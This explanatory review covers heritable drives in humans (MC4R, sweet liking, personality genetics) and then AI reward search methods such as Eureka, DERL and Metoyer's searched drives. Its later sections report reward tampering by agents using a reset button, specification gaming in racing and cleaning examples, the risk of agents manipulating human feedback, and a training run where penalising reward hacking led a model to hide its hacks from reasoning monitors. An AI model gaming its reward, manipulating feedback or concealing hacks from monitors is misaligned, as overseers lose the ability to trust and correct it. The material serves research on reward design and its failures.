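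Weight alone is poor evidence of a stronger drive to eat, because people can also gain weight by using less energy. *Cross-species studies implicate the melanocortin 3 receptor more strongly in the control* reports that people and mice without working MC4R overeat and also use less energy. A closely related receptor, MC3R, responds to the same signalling molecules, but mice that lack it do not overeat. About 2,400 people with faulty copies of its gene were no heavier than expected, though they were shorter and reached puberty later. A gene's place in a pathway is therefore not enough to show that it affects appetite.

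Experiments with meals give more direct evidence about reward. *Genetic Variants Influencing Taste Perception and Food Preferences* describes a study comparing people with MC4R deficiency, obese people without it, and lean people. Those with the deficiency had a stronger preference for a high-fat meal but liked a high-sugar meal less than either of the other groups. The deficiency seems to change how rewarding fat is relative to sugar, since greater hunger alone should have made them like both meals more.

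Brain imaging also suggests an effect on reward. Van der Klaauw, von dem Hagen and colleagues (2014), in *Obesity-Associated Melanocortin-4 Receptor Mutations Are Associated With Changes in the Brain Response*, showed pictures of appetising food to eight obese people with these mutations and ten equally obese people without them. The comparison helps separate the gene's effect from that of obesity, but the groups were far too small for a precise estimate.

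The MC4R gene provides the clearest human example of an inherited difference in how the body's condition affects the drive to eat. But faulty copies are too rare to explain much of the variation in appetite between ordinary infants.

### Liking for sweetness

Researchers can measure liking for sweetness by giving people sugar water, which avoids some of the associations people have with particular foods. *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits* reviews the twin studies that used this method. Genetic differences accounted for 41–49% of the variation in liking for strong solutions in research that included 663 British female twins. Among 572 Americans, the estimate for a weaker solution was 27%. The samples and methods also differed, so the gap may not be due to the strength of the solution.

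Estimates from questions about food are similar. *Genetic influences on diet in young Swedish adults* estimated a heritability of 43.7% for sweet foods, with a 95% interval from 37.0% to 50.4%. The estimates for individual items were 45.3% for sweets, 32.9% for jam and marmalade, and 54.4% for black coffee. Few people like coffee at first, so a preference can evidently be highly heritable even if people acquire it through experience.

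Genome studies have begun to identify the variants involved. In 2017 Susanna Søberg and colleagues studied about 6,500 Danes and linked a taste for sweets to variants of *FGF21*, the gene for a hormone the liver releases after a person eats sugar. This suggests that differences in sweet preference can arise from the body's response to sugar after eating as well as from its taste. In 2022 Sebastian May-Wilson and colleagues analysed how much 161,625 British adults liked 139 foods and drinks. Liking was about twice as heritable as consumption, as one would expect if price, habit and other people's cooking also affect what people eat. The genetic influences on liking rich and sugary foods were unrelated to those on liking vegetables or acquired tastes such as coffee, so people do not seem to inherit a single drive for food that varies only in strength.

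### The dopamine receptor that failed to replicate

The search for genes behind novelty seeking began with *DRD4*, a plausible candidate because it encodes a receptor for dopamine, which is important in reward. The gene contains a sequence that repeats more times in some people than in others. In 1996 two teams, one testing 124 Israelis and the other 315 Americans, reported that people with a longer version scored higher on a novelty-seeking questionnaire.

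Other researchers could not reproduce the result reliably. In 2002 Avraham Kluger and colleagues combined 20 comparisons covering 3,907 people and found an average effect close to zero. Thirteen comparisons found an effect in the original direction and seven in the opposite one. Most other claims from this period, when researchers tested a few favoured genes in small samples, also failed to replicate reliably.

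Later data show why such samples were too small. Schwaba, Clapp Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* that a typical variant linked to extraversion shifts a person's score by 0.009 standard deviations per copy. If both versions of such a variant are equally common, it accounts for about 0.004% of the variation in extraversion. A study of that variant alone would need about 190,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. The repeated sequence in *DRD4* could have had a larger effect, but then the follow-up studies should have found it more consistently.

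Genes found by searching the whole genome have fared better. After a British study linked *CADM2* to risk taking, *Replication and characterization of CADM2 and MSRA genes on human behavior* tested the gene in up to 140,487 23andMe customers and confirmed its association with several aspects of personality.

### Genome studies of extraversion and openness

The largest genome studies measure five broad personality traits, two of which overlap with the drives discussed here. Extraversion includes sociability, assertiveness and energy, and openness to experience includes curiosity and imagination. Neither is strictly a drive. For example, someone may score high on extraversion because they find company rewarding or because they are confident at parties.

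Genome studies are rapidly finding more genetic associations with personality. In 2024 *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* reported 14 regions of the genome associated with extraversion and 7 with openness. The following year Schwaba and colleagues combined data from 46 groups of participants and found 258 variants associated with extraversion (in 662,617 people) and 126 with openness (in 611,985). The version published in *Nature*, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), reports 1,260 variants in total for the five traits. Common variants explained 4.8–9.3% of the differences in measured scores, or 9.3–13.3% for questionnaires of typical reliability.

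These associations also hold within families. Schwaba and colleagues calculated a *polygenic index*, which adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, for fraternal twins in 7,707 Dutch and British families. The index predicted personality differences between twins in the same family just as well as it predicted differences between unrelated people. For educational attainment, prediction is only about 60% as strong within families. The researchers also repeated the genome search within families, using up to 50,725 people. The genetic correlation between these results and those of the main search was 1.00 for extraversion and 0.94 for openness.

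The variants therefore seem to influence personality, rather than merely being markers of ancestry or the parents' home. Predictions for individuals remain weak, as the index for extraversion explains only about 3.6% of the differences in scores. Almost all participants in the main analyses had European ancestry, so the estimates may not apply to people of other ancestries.

The new data do not support the theory, proposed by some psychologists, that differences in extraversion and openness come largely from the dopamine system. Schwaba and colleagues tested whether the genetic variants associated with these traits lie disproportionately in genes that are especially active in dopamine-producing neurons. These neurons did not stand out from other types. Dopamine may still contribute, and reward involves many other kinds of cell, but the result gives no reason to treat either trait as a measure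 of dopamine function.

### Why the variation persists

*Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* argued for mutation–selection balance on the grounds that common variants contributed little to personality variation and that more inbred people had less desirable scores. Newer studies have changed the evidence on both points.

Common variants now appear to matter somewhat more, which leaves less for rare variants to explain. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence*, Hill, Arslan and colleagues (2018) looked for genetic influence that common variants don't explain in about 20,000 members of Scottish families. Relatives share long stretches of DNA, so comparing them captures rare variants that ordinary genome studies miss. For neuroticism, common variants explained 11% of the differences between people, and these additional genetic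 effects explained another 19%. For extraversion, the additional effects explained 5%, with a standard error just as large, so they could easily be zero. The case for rare variants is therefore much stronger for neuroticism than for extraversion.

A different kind of evidence supports selection against harmful mutations for all five traits. Schwaba and colleagues found that the variants associated with these traits are concentrated in genes where mutations that cut a protein short are unusually rare, presumably because selection removes them. They consider this inconsistent with the theory that balancing selection maintains personality differences. This is a serious problem for the theory as a general explanation, but balancing selection could still maintain some individual variants. The mutations may also have been harmful for reasons unrelated to personality.

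There is now more evidence on inbreeding, but the picture is not much clearer. In *The Association of Genotype-Based Inbreeding Coefficient*, Verweij, Abdellaoui and colleagues (2014) studied about 4,500 people from a Finnish cohort with unusually large differences in inbreeding. More inbred people reported less physical pleasure and less pleasure in company. These questions measure reward more directly than a general personality score does, but the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.03 after adjustment for ancestry. More inbred people also had lower incomes and less education, which might explain part of the difference.

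Such social differences are a general problem for this method. *Influence of autozygosity on common disease risk across the phenotypic spectrum* reduced the problem in disease research by comparing siblings, or by studying only the children of first cousins. Fieder and Huber excluded close relatives from their recent study, so they could not compare siblings. They found that more inbred people were less agreeable and conscientious as well as less open, again with very small effects. The newer data make balancing selection less likely as the main explanation, but they do not show that mutation and selection acted on reward.

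### From heritable behaviour to inherited reward

A heritable preference in adults need not be an inherited reward. Suppose that one person eats more sweets than another. Any of the following inherited differences could be responsible:

| What differs | How it could lead someone to eat more sweets | What would help to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Sugar produces a stronger reward signal | Liking for drinks that taste equally sweet to both people |
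| Learning | Fewer pleasant experiences are enough to form a preference | Choices from the first taste onwards |
| Perception | The same drink tastes sweeter | Ratings of sweetness as well as liking |
| Body | Higher energy use causes more hunger | Measurements of energy use and hormones |
| Chosen surroundings | A sociable person joins friends who snack | Records of experience over time |

Upbringing can produce the same behaviour without any inherited difference. Twin and sibling comparisons help to exclude that explanation, but they do not distinguish between the rows of the table. For example, a variant that makes people hungrier by changing their metabolism will still predict their eating when researchers compare siblings.

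Personality research gives examples of several of these routes. Two genes linked to personality, *CADM2* and *FOXP2*, affect how connections between brain cells change with experience. *Personality Genomics* suggests that these genes may alter how people learn from rewards. If so, two people could receive the same reward and develop different preferences. Schwaba and colleagues also found evidence that body weight, education and smoking influence personality scores, so a variant that affects weight could appear in a study of personality without first acting on any personality mechanism. People whose genes predispose them to openness tend to move to cosmopolitan areas, where they may become even more open.

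A difference in reward can be confused with a difference in learning speed. Suppose that a child's estimate of how good a new food is starts at 0 and moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward at each tasting. For one child, with a reward of 2 and a fraction of 10%, the estimate after five tastings is 0.82. For another, with a reward of 1 and a fraction of 30%, it is 0.83. The two children will seem to like the food equally, although the first finds it twice as rewarding. After 50 tastings the estimates are 1.99 and 1.00, so repeated measurements could distinguish the children where a single questionnaire could not.

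Measurements taken early in life are less influenced by learning. A baby who has had only milk cannot have learned a taste for sweets from peers, although measures of feeding still depend on the baby's mouth and stomach and on how parents answer the questionnaire. When a variant acts through a known receptor pathway, researchers can also trace its effect before it reaches behaviour. This makes MC4R strong evidence, whereas researchers don't know how most variants linked to extraversion affect sociability.

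The most informative study would combine these approaches by following siblings who inherited different variants, measuring what they perceive and how hungry they are, and recording their choices as they learn about new rewards. Behaviour alone could not show whether a sibling had a stronger drive or simply chose more consistently, so researchers would also need another measure of reward, such as a response in the brain.

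## AI engineering experiments: learned and searched rewards

Testing one reward function means training a learner with it, usually from scratch. The early exhaustive and genetic searches could run thousands of tests because their worlds were tiny. A simulated robot hand or a language model needs far more training, so engineers have tried to find good rewards with fewer tests. They have calculated how small changes to a reward would affect performance, evolved rewards in populations of learners, and had language models write rewards as computer code. All these methods produce a *searched reward*, a reward function found by automatic search rather than written by hand.

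### Following the slope of performance

In 2010 Sorg, Singh and Lewis published a method that improved a reward function while an agent was using it. Their agent chose its actions by planning. A small change in the reward changes how the agent ranks its plans, which changes how likely it is to take each action, which changes its score on the designer's objective. If each of these links is smooth, calculus gives the slope of the score with respect to the reward, and the algorithm can move the reward a little way uphill. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* points out that this worked only for agents that plan with a model of their environment, and extended the idea to agents that learn a policy from experience. The newer method repeats four steps:

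1. The agent acts with its current policy.
2. It updates the policy to raise the sum of the task reward and a learned extra reward.
3. The algorithm calculates how the parameters of the extra reward affected this update, and how the updated policy affects the task reward alone. Multiplying the two gives the slope.
4. It moves the parameters of the extra reward a small step up the slope.

Suppose an agent chooses between two levers and presses the right one with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). The policy parameter θ starts at 0, which gives a probability of ½. The right lever earns a task reward of 1, and the left earns nothing. Pressing the right lever also earns an extra reward η, which starts at 0. At θ = 0, the probability rises by ¼ per unit of θ, so with a learning rate of 0.4, an average update moves θ to 0.4 × ¼ × (1 + η) = 0.1 × (1 + η). Each unit of η therefore adds 0.1 to θ, and each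 unit of θ adds about 0.25 to the expected task reward. The slope of expected task reward with respect to η is about 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the algorithm raises η. If the right lever earned a negative task reward, the slope would be negative and η would fall.

The learned rewards improved the average score on all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% on nine of them, on a scale based on human scores. However, the comparison favoured the new method, because the researchers tried several settings of the extra reward for each game and reported the best, while the ordinary agent kept its default settings. They also tested the method on five simulated robots, whose task reward arrived only every 20 steps, without tuning it separately for each robot. It improved performance on four and worsened it on the fifth. On three of the robots, agents that received only the learned reward did about as well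 as agents that received both rewards, so the learned reward must have contained much of the information in the task reward.

This algorithm requires an exact description of how the learner changes its policy. Evolution cannot follow it, because natural selection depends only on which animals reproduce.

### Rewards trained over whole lifetimes

The 2018 method judged each change to the reward by its effect on the next policy update. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead trained rewards to improve what an agent achieved over its whole lifetime, which could include hundreds of attempts at a task. Each new agent started with a random policy and inherited only the reward function. Tracing the reward's effects through thousands of updates would have taken too much computation, so the algorithm traced them through a limited number and used a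 learned estimate of what the agent would achieve afterwards.

The reward function was a neural network with a memory of the agent's whole life. Zheng and colleagues trained a separate one for each of several small grid worlds:

- **A hidden goal.** The goal stayed in one place throughout a lifetime of 200 attempts. The network rewarded visits to new places until the agent found the goal, then rewarded going straight there. Ordinary novelty bonuses kept the agent exploring after it no longer needed to.
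- **Objects of uncertain value.** Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, with the values fixed for each lifetime. The network directed the agent to try A and C, then rewarded it for returning to the better one. It always discouraged B.
- **Values that changed on a schedule.** A and C swapped values every 250 attempts. A few attempts before a swap, the network began to penalise the agent's current favourite. This made the agent's choices more random and helped it to adjust quickly.

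These networks did more than an inherited taste for novelty could. The agents could not remember from one attempt to the next what A and C were worth, and the reward network supplied some of the memory they lacked. Animals have simpler mechanisms of this kind, such as a taste for food that fades as they eat, but the experiment does not show that evolution could produce anything as elaborate as these networks.

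The learned rewards also worked for agents that differed from those in training. In the world with three objects, Zheng and colleagues swapped the left and right actions and the up and down actions, or added four diagonal moves. They also replaced the learning algorithm with Q-learning. The learned reward still helped because it depended on where the agent arrived, not on which action took it there. A method that passed on a trained policy did better than the reward under the original conditions but poorly after the swap. This supports Rolls's argument that inheriting goals is more efficient than inheriting actions, at least when the body or the environment may change.

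Zheng and colleagues tested whether a reward remained useful for a new learner, not whether it remained the best one. Their result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Booth and colleagues that changing the learner almost completely reordered thousands of reward functions.

### Evolving rewards for a team game

Another approach is to change the rewards within a population of agents while they learn. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used this approach to train 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game *Quake III Arena*. Two teams tried to capture each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes won. The agents saw only the screen and their game points.

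Winning is a poor reward to learn from, because a single result follows thousands of actions. Each agent therefore had its own rule for converting game points into reward. One agent's rule might give twice as much reward for capturing a flag as for tagging an opponent, and another's ten times as much. In the inner loop, each agent learned to increase its own reward. In the outer loop, the algorithm estimated each agent's skill from its wins and losses, and replaced weak agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The copies kept what the stronger agents had learned, whereas newborn agents in Kanagawa and Doya's simulations had to learn everything from scratch. Keeping this learning greatly reduces the training needed, but makes it harder to tell whether an agent succeeded because of its reward or because of the policy it inherited.

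The trained agents beat strong human players on maps that neither had seen before. Two professional game testers practised against a fixed pair of agents for 12 hours but won only 25% of their games. The agents had faster reactions and better aim, but they kept their lead when Jaderberg and colleagues reduced their accuracy to the human level. An agent rewarded only for winning learned nothing, and the best agent with hand-tuned rewards played worse than strong humans. These results are good evidence that rewarding steps towards victory was necessary, but weaker evidence that evolving those rewards was better than choosing them by hand, because the successful system also had a new network design and trained its agents as a population.

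### Eureka and rewards written as code

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots. Given a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defined what the robot could sense and do, GPT-4 wrote 16 reward programs. The system trained a policy with each program and scored the policy on the task itself, for example by whether the robot had turned a cup. GPT-4 then received the best program, its score and a summary of how each part of the reward had changed during training, and wrote 16 revised programs. Each search lasted five rounds, and the system ran five searches per task, so each task required up to 400 training runs.

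GPT-4 could change numbers in the reward function, rewrite a term or add a new one. In one example, it turned a reward for rotating an object correctly into one term of a weighted sum and added a penalty for spinning the object too fast. These changes differ from biological mutations because GPT-4 could use information about robots, the simulator's code and the results of earlier training. The search is therefore better evidence of what engineers can find than of what evolution could have found.

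Ma and colleagues report that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% appears to count ties as wins, because in the detailed results Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. The learning algorithm's settings had been tuned for the human rewards, which probably put Eureka at a disadvantage, but the human designers may not have tested anything like 400 versions for each task. The comparison shows that automatic search can replace expert work, but not that GPT-4 would write better rewards than an expert with the same number of training runs.

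### Improving the search

Eureka bases each round only on the best reward from the round before, so it can lose a good idea if a later round goes badly. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps every reward function in a branching tree. The system chooses which one to develop next by weighing its score against how often the search has already explored that branch. It then prompts the language model to make a specific kind of change, such as adjusting weights, combining two good rewards or writing one unlike any in the tree.

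*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards found so far and prompts the language model to play three roles. An "Explorer" proposes unusual rewards, a "Guardian" makes small changes to improve stability, and an "Evolver" combines successful rewards. The Explorer makes most of the proposals in the early rounds, and the other two make most of the later ones.

Both systems outperformed Eureka when each method could test the same number of rewards. The table gives average scores on a set of standard robot tasks, scaled so that 0 matches training on the bare task measure and 1 matches training on an expert's reward. The final column, calculated from the published task scores, leaves out a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet.

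| Language model | System | All tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Eureka | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | RF-Agent | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-Max | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Qwen3-Max | R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

The cabinet task has a large effect on the average because the expert's reward hardly works there. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the expert's reward scored 0.12 and R2E scored 1.00, which gave R2E a normalised score of about 8. R2E did succeed on this task, but such a high score makes the average a poor guide to the other tasks. Without the cabinet, the newer systems still beat Eureka, though by much less. RF-Agent's advantage was also larger with the weaker language model, which suggests that careful search matters more when the individual proposals are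 worse.

Building on earlier rewards seems to help more than generating many at once. Chang and colleagues tested R2E on a robot hand doing a task with a pen. When R2E tried 16 rewards in a single round, the hand succeeded 39% of the time with the best one. When it tried 20 over five rounds of four, the best success rate was 60%.

These gains require a lot of computing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent does not reduce the need for repeated training. RF-Agent tested 80 rewards for each standard task and up to 512 for each of ten harder tasks with two robot hands.

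### Training the reward writer

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DERL, a system that uses reinforcement learning to train the language model that writes the rewards. In the systems described so far, that model never changes. In DERL, a small language model, the *proposer*, writes several reward formulas. Each formula trains a separate copy of another language model to do a task, and that copy's success on validation problems becomes the proposer's reward. The proposer gradually becomes more likely to write formulas that train successful models.

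The proposer combines four measurements that the researchers supply, rather than writing free-form code. In household and science tasks, g₁ records success, while g₂, g₃ and g₄ score the steps in the early, middle and late parts of an attempt. One possible formula is g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3. A successful attempt (g₁ = 1) with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts would receive a reward of 1 + 0.5 × 1/2 − 0/3 = 1.25.

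DERL greatly improved a model's performance on kinds of household task absent from its training. The model succeeded 29.7% of the time when rewarded only for success, and 30.5% when rewarded with a simple average of the four measurements. The best hand-designed method reached 56.3%, DERL's standard version reached 65.0%, and a version that chose a new reward at each stage of training reached 76.4%. The gains in mathematics were much smaller, probably because checking the final answer already provides a reliable reward. On one set of problems, the standard version raised accuracy from 59.1% to 60.5%.

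Cheng and colleagues also tested whether training the proposer was worthwhile. On school mathematics problems, the final model scored 79.2% with DERL's reward, 77.2% with a reward written by GPT-4o, and 76.5% with the best reward from a random search. All three searches had the same budget. GPT-4o received the results of earlier trials but was not trained on them. The trained proposer was much smaller than GPT-4o, so training seems to have made up for its size.

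### Keeping a variety of objectives

All the searches above try to find a good reward for a known task. *Habitats* has no set task. It starts with three or four reward programs and tries to build up a varied collection of behaviours. After training one policy for each reward, it scores every policy under every reward. In this invented example, each row is a policy and each column a reward:

| | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C |
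|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on A | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Policy trained on B | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Policy trained on C | 1 | 2 | 9 |

A reward is kept if the policy trained on it scores higher under that reward than any other policy does, and higher than random behaviour. Rewards A and C are kept, but B is removed because the policy trained on A scores higher under B than B's own policy does. This rule removes rewards that are too hard to learn from in the time allowed and rewards whose behaviour another reward already produces. One language model then uses the table to identify which kinds of behaviour are missing, and another writes rewards to produce them.

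*Habitats* produced more varied final collections than two simpler methods did. On a measure of how differently the policies scored across the rewards, it reached 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a version without the planning model and 0.16 for one that wrote each reward independently. Each figure comes from only three runs per environment, and the rewards used for the measure differed between methods. A simulated cheetah learned to run backwards, crawl and jump, although nobody had specified these behaviours.

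A test on ten new card games provides a fairer comparison. For each collection, a controller learned to choose among 15 policies, which were not trained further. After 10,000 games of practice, the controller with the *Habitats* policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 games. The controllers with policies from the simpler methods won 53% and 47%.

The survival rule in *Habitats* favours distinct rewards directly, and the planning model can replace variety that the population has lost. In one run, a versatile policy displaced several specialists, and new specialists filled the gaps in later rounds. Because a reward doesn't produce more offspring by being rare, this variety, unlike the mixture of robot foragers and trackers, doesn't show that different types would last under natural selection.

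### Searching for the learning rule

Engineers can also keep the reward fixed and search for a better way to learn from it. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) reports an automatic search that found a rule for updating an agent's policy and predictions. In terms of Sorg and colleagues' six types of agent, this search improves the learner's settings, while a reward search improves the reward it learns from. The rule made agents predict useful features of the near future, including events with large rewards.

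According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a learning rule found by automated search outperformed hand-designed ones on Atari games and also worked in several types of game not used in the search. A second search with more varied environments produced an even better rule. Improving the learner can therefore bring some of the benefits that engineers seek from better rewards. A searched reward may also become less useful as learning algorithms improve, since optimal rewards theory predicts that extra rewards help less as a learner's limits disappear.

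### A searched set of drives

In October 2026, Metoyer tested whether a reward function found by search would work on a new task and resist a shortcut that was absent during the search. The agents moved through small grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes. Each reward function had four needs, which an agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, or opening or closing a door or box. The search set twelve parameters, three for each need: its weight, how much an event relieved it, and how quickly it returned.

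Every need started each attempt at 0.5 and stayed between 0 and 1. The agent received the ordinary task reward plus

V(before) − V(after), where V = sum of weight × need²

In the reward that the search selected, doors and boxes had a weight of 0.406, and one event brought the need from 0.5 to 0. The first door therefore earned 0.406 × 0.5² = 0.10. This need never refilled, so later doors earned nothing. The same was true of picking up and dropping objects, and only the need for new views refilled. Relieving all four needs once earned 0.64, the most an agent could gain from them in one attempt.

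Metoyer compared two searches of 120 candidates each. One drew candidates at random. The other used CMA-ES, which repeatedly draws new candidates from a range centred on the more successful earlier ones. Metoyer trained agents with each candidate on two tasks, three times per task, for a total of 1,440 training runs. Three finalists from each search then had ten fresh runs on each task, bringing the total to 1,560. The score was the average success rate over the course of training, so both faster learning and a higher final success rate raised it. Before the search began, Metoyer published the code, the rules for choosing winners and the planned statistical tests, so the results could not influence those choices.

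### Why the best scores fell

The finalists' scores changed considerably in the fresh runs:

| Search method | Score in the search | Score in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random search | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random search | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The highest of many noisy scores can be expected to fall when retested, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose that 120 rewards all have a true score of 0.55, and that each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best would appear to score about 0.68, then average 0.55 when retested.

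Choosing the highest of 120 scores cannot be the whole explanation, because the random search's finalists were chosen the same way and their scores rose. The new runs used different random layouts and starting conditions, which may have suited the random search's rewards better, but Metoyer did not test this. The retest reversed the ranking of the two groups. Without it, CMA-ES would have seemed clearly better at finding rewards for these tasks.

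### Success on a new task

The best finalist from each search entered a final comparison with 20 new runs per task. DoorKey and UnlockPickup had been used in the search, but KeyCorridor was new. It required the agent to find a key in a side room and then open a locked door. The table gives learning scores, with the number of runs that solved the task in brackets.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor |
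|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| With drives from random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| With drives from CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| With hand-designed drives | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On the new task, the CMA-ES reward beat the first three alternatives in all the planned tests, so its benefit extended beyond the two tasks used in the search. But agents using it solved KeyCorridor in only 4 of 20 runs, whereas agents using a hand-designed reward from Metoyer's earlier work solved it in all 20.

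The hand-designed reward had an advantage on KeyCorridor because it counted only the events that mattered there, picking up the key and opening the locked door. On UnlockPickup, where it responded to any object or door, it did much worse than the CMA-ES reward. Metoyer suggests that on KeyCorridor, agents with the CMA-ES reward used up their drive to open doors on the first door they came to, before reaching the locked one. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the hand-designed drive for doors, unlike the CMA-ES one, also refilled over time.

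### A button that reset the needs

Metoyer then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward and gave half of them a free action that set every need to zero. Using this action is *reward tampering*, which means raising the reward by interfering with the process that computes it or with its inputs, without doing the task. Metoyer had predicted that learning would collapse, because the reset gave a reward of 0.64 at the start of an attempt. The average learning score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents trained on the task reward alone had scored 0.286 in the earlier comparison, so the extra reward seems to have been worse than none when the reset was available.

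The agents gained very little extra reward by tampering. The drives gave an average of 0.637 per attempt with the reset and 0.592 without it. An agent could also have pressed the button once and then gone on to solve the task. Tampering probably did more harm by weakening the guidance that the drives provided. After a reset, picking up the key or opening the door could no longer relieve a need, and three of the four needs did not refill. The agent then had to learn the rest of the task from the ordinary reward, while the button remained a distraction.

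Near the end of training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less often than the 14.3% expected if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. Their behaviour overall stayed close to random, whereas agents without a working reset became much more decisive. A monitor that checked only for constant pressing could therefore have missed the failure.

The hand-designed reward in Metoyer's earlier paper had failed similarly. The experiment therefore shows only that the search didn't protect this reward from failure, not that searched rewards are more fragile than hand-written ones. Neither search had included a reset, so a reward that could withstand one would have had no advantage.

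### What better scores say about robustness

Zheng and colleagues also gave agents new actions, and the learned reward still worked. The diagonal moves let agents reach the same objects in new ways, whereas Metoyer's reset let an agent collect the reward without the events that were supposed to earn it. A reward can therefore carry over well to new bodies or learning algorithms and still fail when an agent gains access to the reward's inputs, so the two kinds of robustness need separate tests.

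Most of the robot results are narrower still, because the main comparisons for Eureka, RF-Agent and R2E scored the final rewards on the same tasks and measures that had guided the search. New training runs help rule out a lucky result, but they cannot show what would happen in a different environment. Eureka and RF-Agent also report the average of each run's best checkpoint, so a policy that performs well halfway through training and then deteriorates is scored on its peak performance.

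Held-out tasks give better evidence, although success on one set may be a poor predictor of success on another. DERL's staged version completed 98.2% of science tasks of familiar kinds and 31.3% of those of unfamiliar kinds. The standard version completed 47.7% and 30.1%, so the staged version roughly doubled the score on familiar kinds but barely improved it on unfamiliar ones.

Metoyer recommends searching across tasks with different structures and including shortcuts that designers can anticipate. If the search environment included a reset button, for example, rewards that failed because of the button would score badly, and the search could discard them. Their replacements might still fail if the agent found another way to change its needs.

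## Arguments from evolved drives to AI reward design

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models and other systems that have far more ways to earn unintended reward than Metoyer's agents had. Some researchers look to evolution for methods of designing rewards for these systems, while others see it as a warning.

### Rewarding something other than the goal

The optimal rewards problem suggests that designers should give a limited agent whatever reward helps it reach their goal, even if that reward differs from the goal. Many designers already do this, because agents learn slowly when they are rewarded only for final success. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained agents to play the team game Dota with a reward that combined many signals from the game. Agents rewarded only for winning and penalised only for losing learned about ten times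 more slowly.

Mathewson also gives an example of such a reward going wrong. Sony's agents for the racing game Gran Turismo received a reward for progress around the track. An agent could collect plenty of this reward by following a fast opponent, without risking a collision, so the designers had to add a reward for overtaking.

As agents become more capable, a reward that differs from the designer's goal may help less and do more harm. If Sorg and colleagues' conjecture is right, an agent without limits gains nothing from such a reward. A more capable agent can also find more ways to raise the reward without serving the goal. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each piece of litter it picks up, and 20 pieces fall each day. The robot can get more reward only by cleaning better if it cannot open its bin, but once it learns to tip the bin onto the floor, it could get 200 a day by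 picking up the same litter ten times.

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt tested this concern by giving agents of different abilities the same faulty rewards. The more capable agents often earned more reward while doing worse on the intended task.

Designers can close some of these gaps. With a potential-based reward, the robot would lose about as much for dropping litter as it gained for picking it up. But this fails if the robot can interfere with the sensor that counts the litter. Metoyer's reset button shows how badly learning can go when an agent can alter the inputs to its reward.

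The advice therefore holds for a particular agent at a particular stage. An agent working on a real task for months will still have limits, so a separate reward may continue to help. But Booth and colleagues found that the best reward can change with the learner, so designers should retest the separate reward whenever the agent improves and remove it if it no longer helps.

### Rewards from the world, adjusted by people

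David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed an ambitious version of this approach in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience, using *grounded* rewards, which are based on an action's measurable consequences in the world rather than a person's prior judgement of it. An agent that helps someone get fitter might learn from the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The person's feedback about how satisfied they are would then adjust how the reward function combines these measurements. In the optimal rewards problem, this human feedback would take the place of fitness in the outer loop.

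Silver and Sutton argue that people could correct a bad reward gradually as they noticed problems. This works only if people can see the problems while they can still fix them. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proposal leaves the main technical problem unsolved, because a capable agent could get more reward by manipulating the person who gives the feedback.

A recent mistake at Google shows how a reward can hide the problem it was supposed to fix. Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and developers can check it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task as intended. In one small training run, a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security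 Report* (2026):

- Features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common over the course of training.
- Terms related to hacking became 61% less common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

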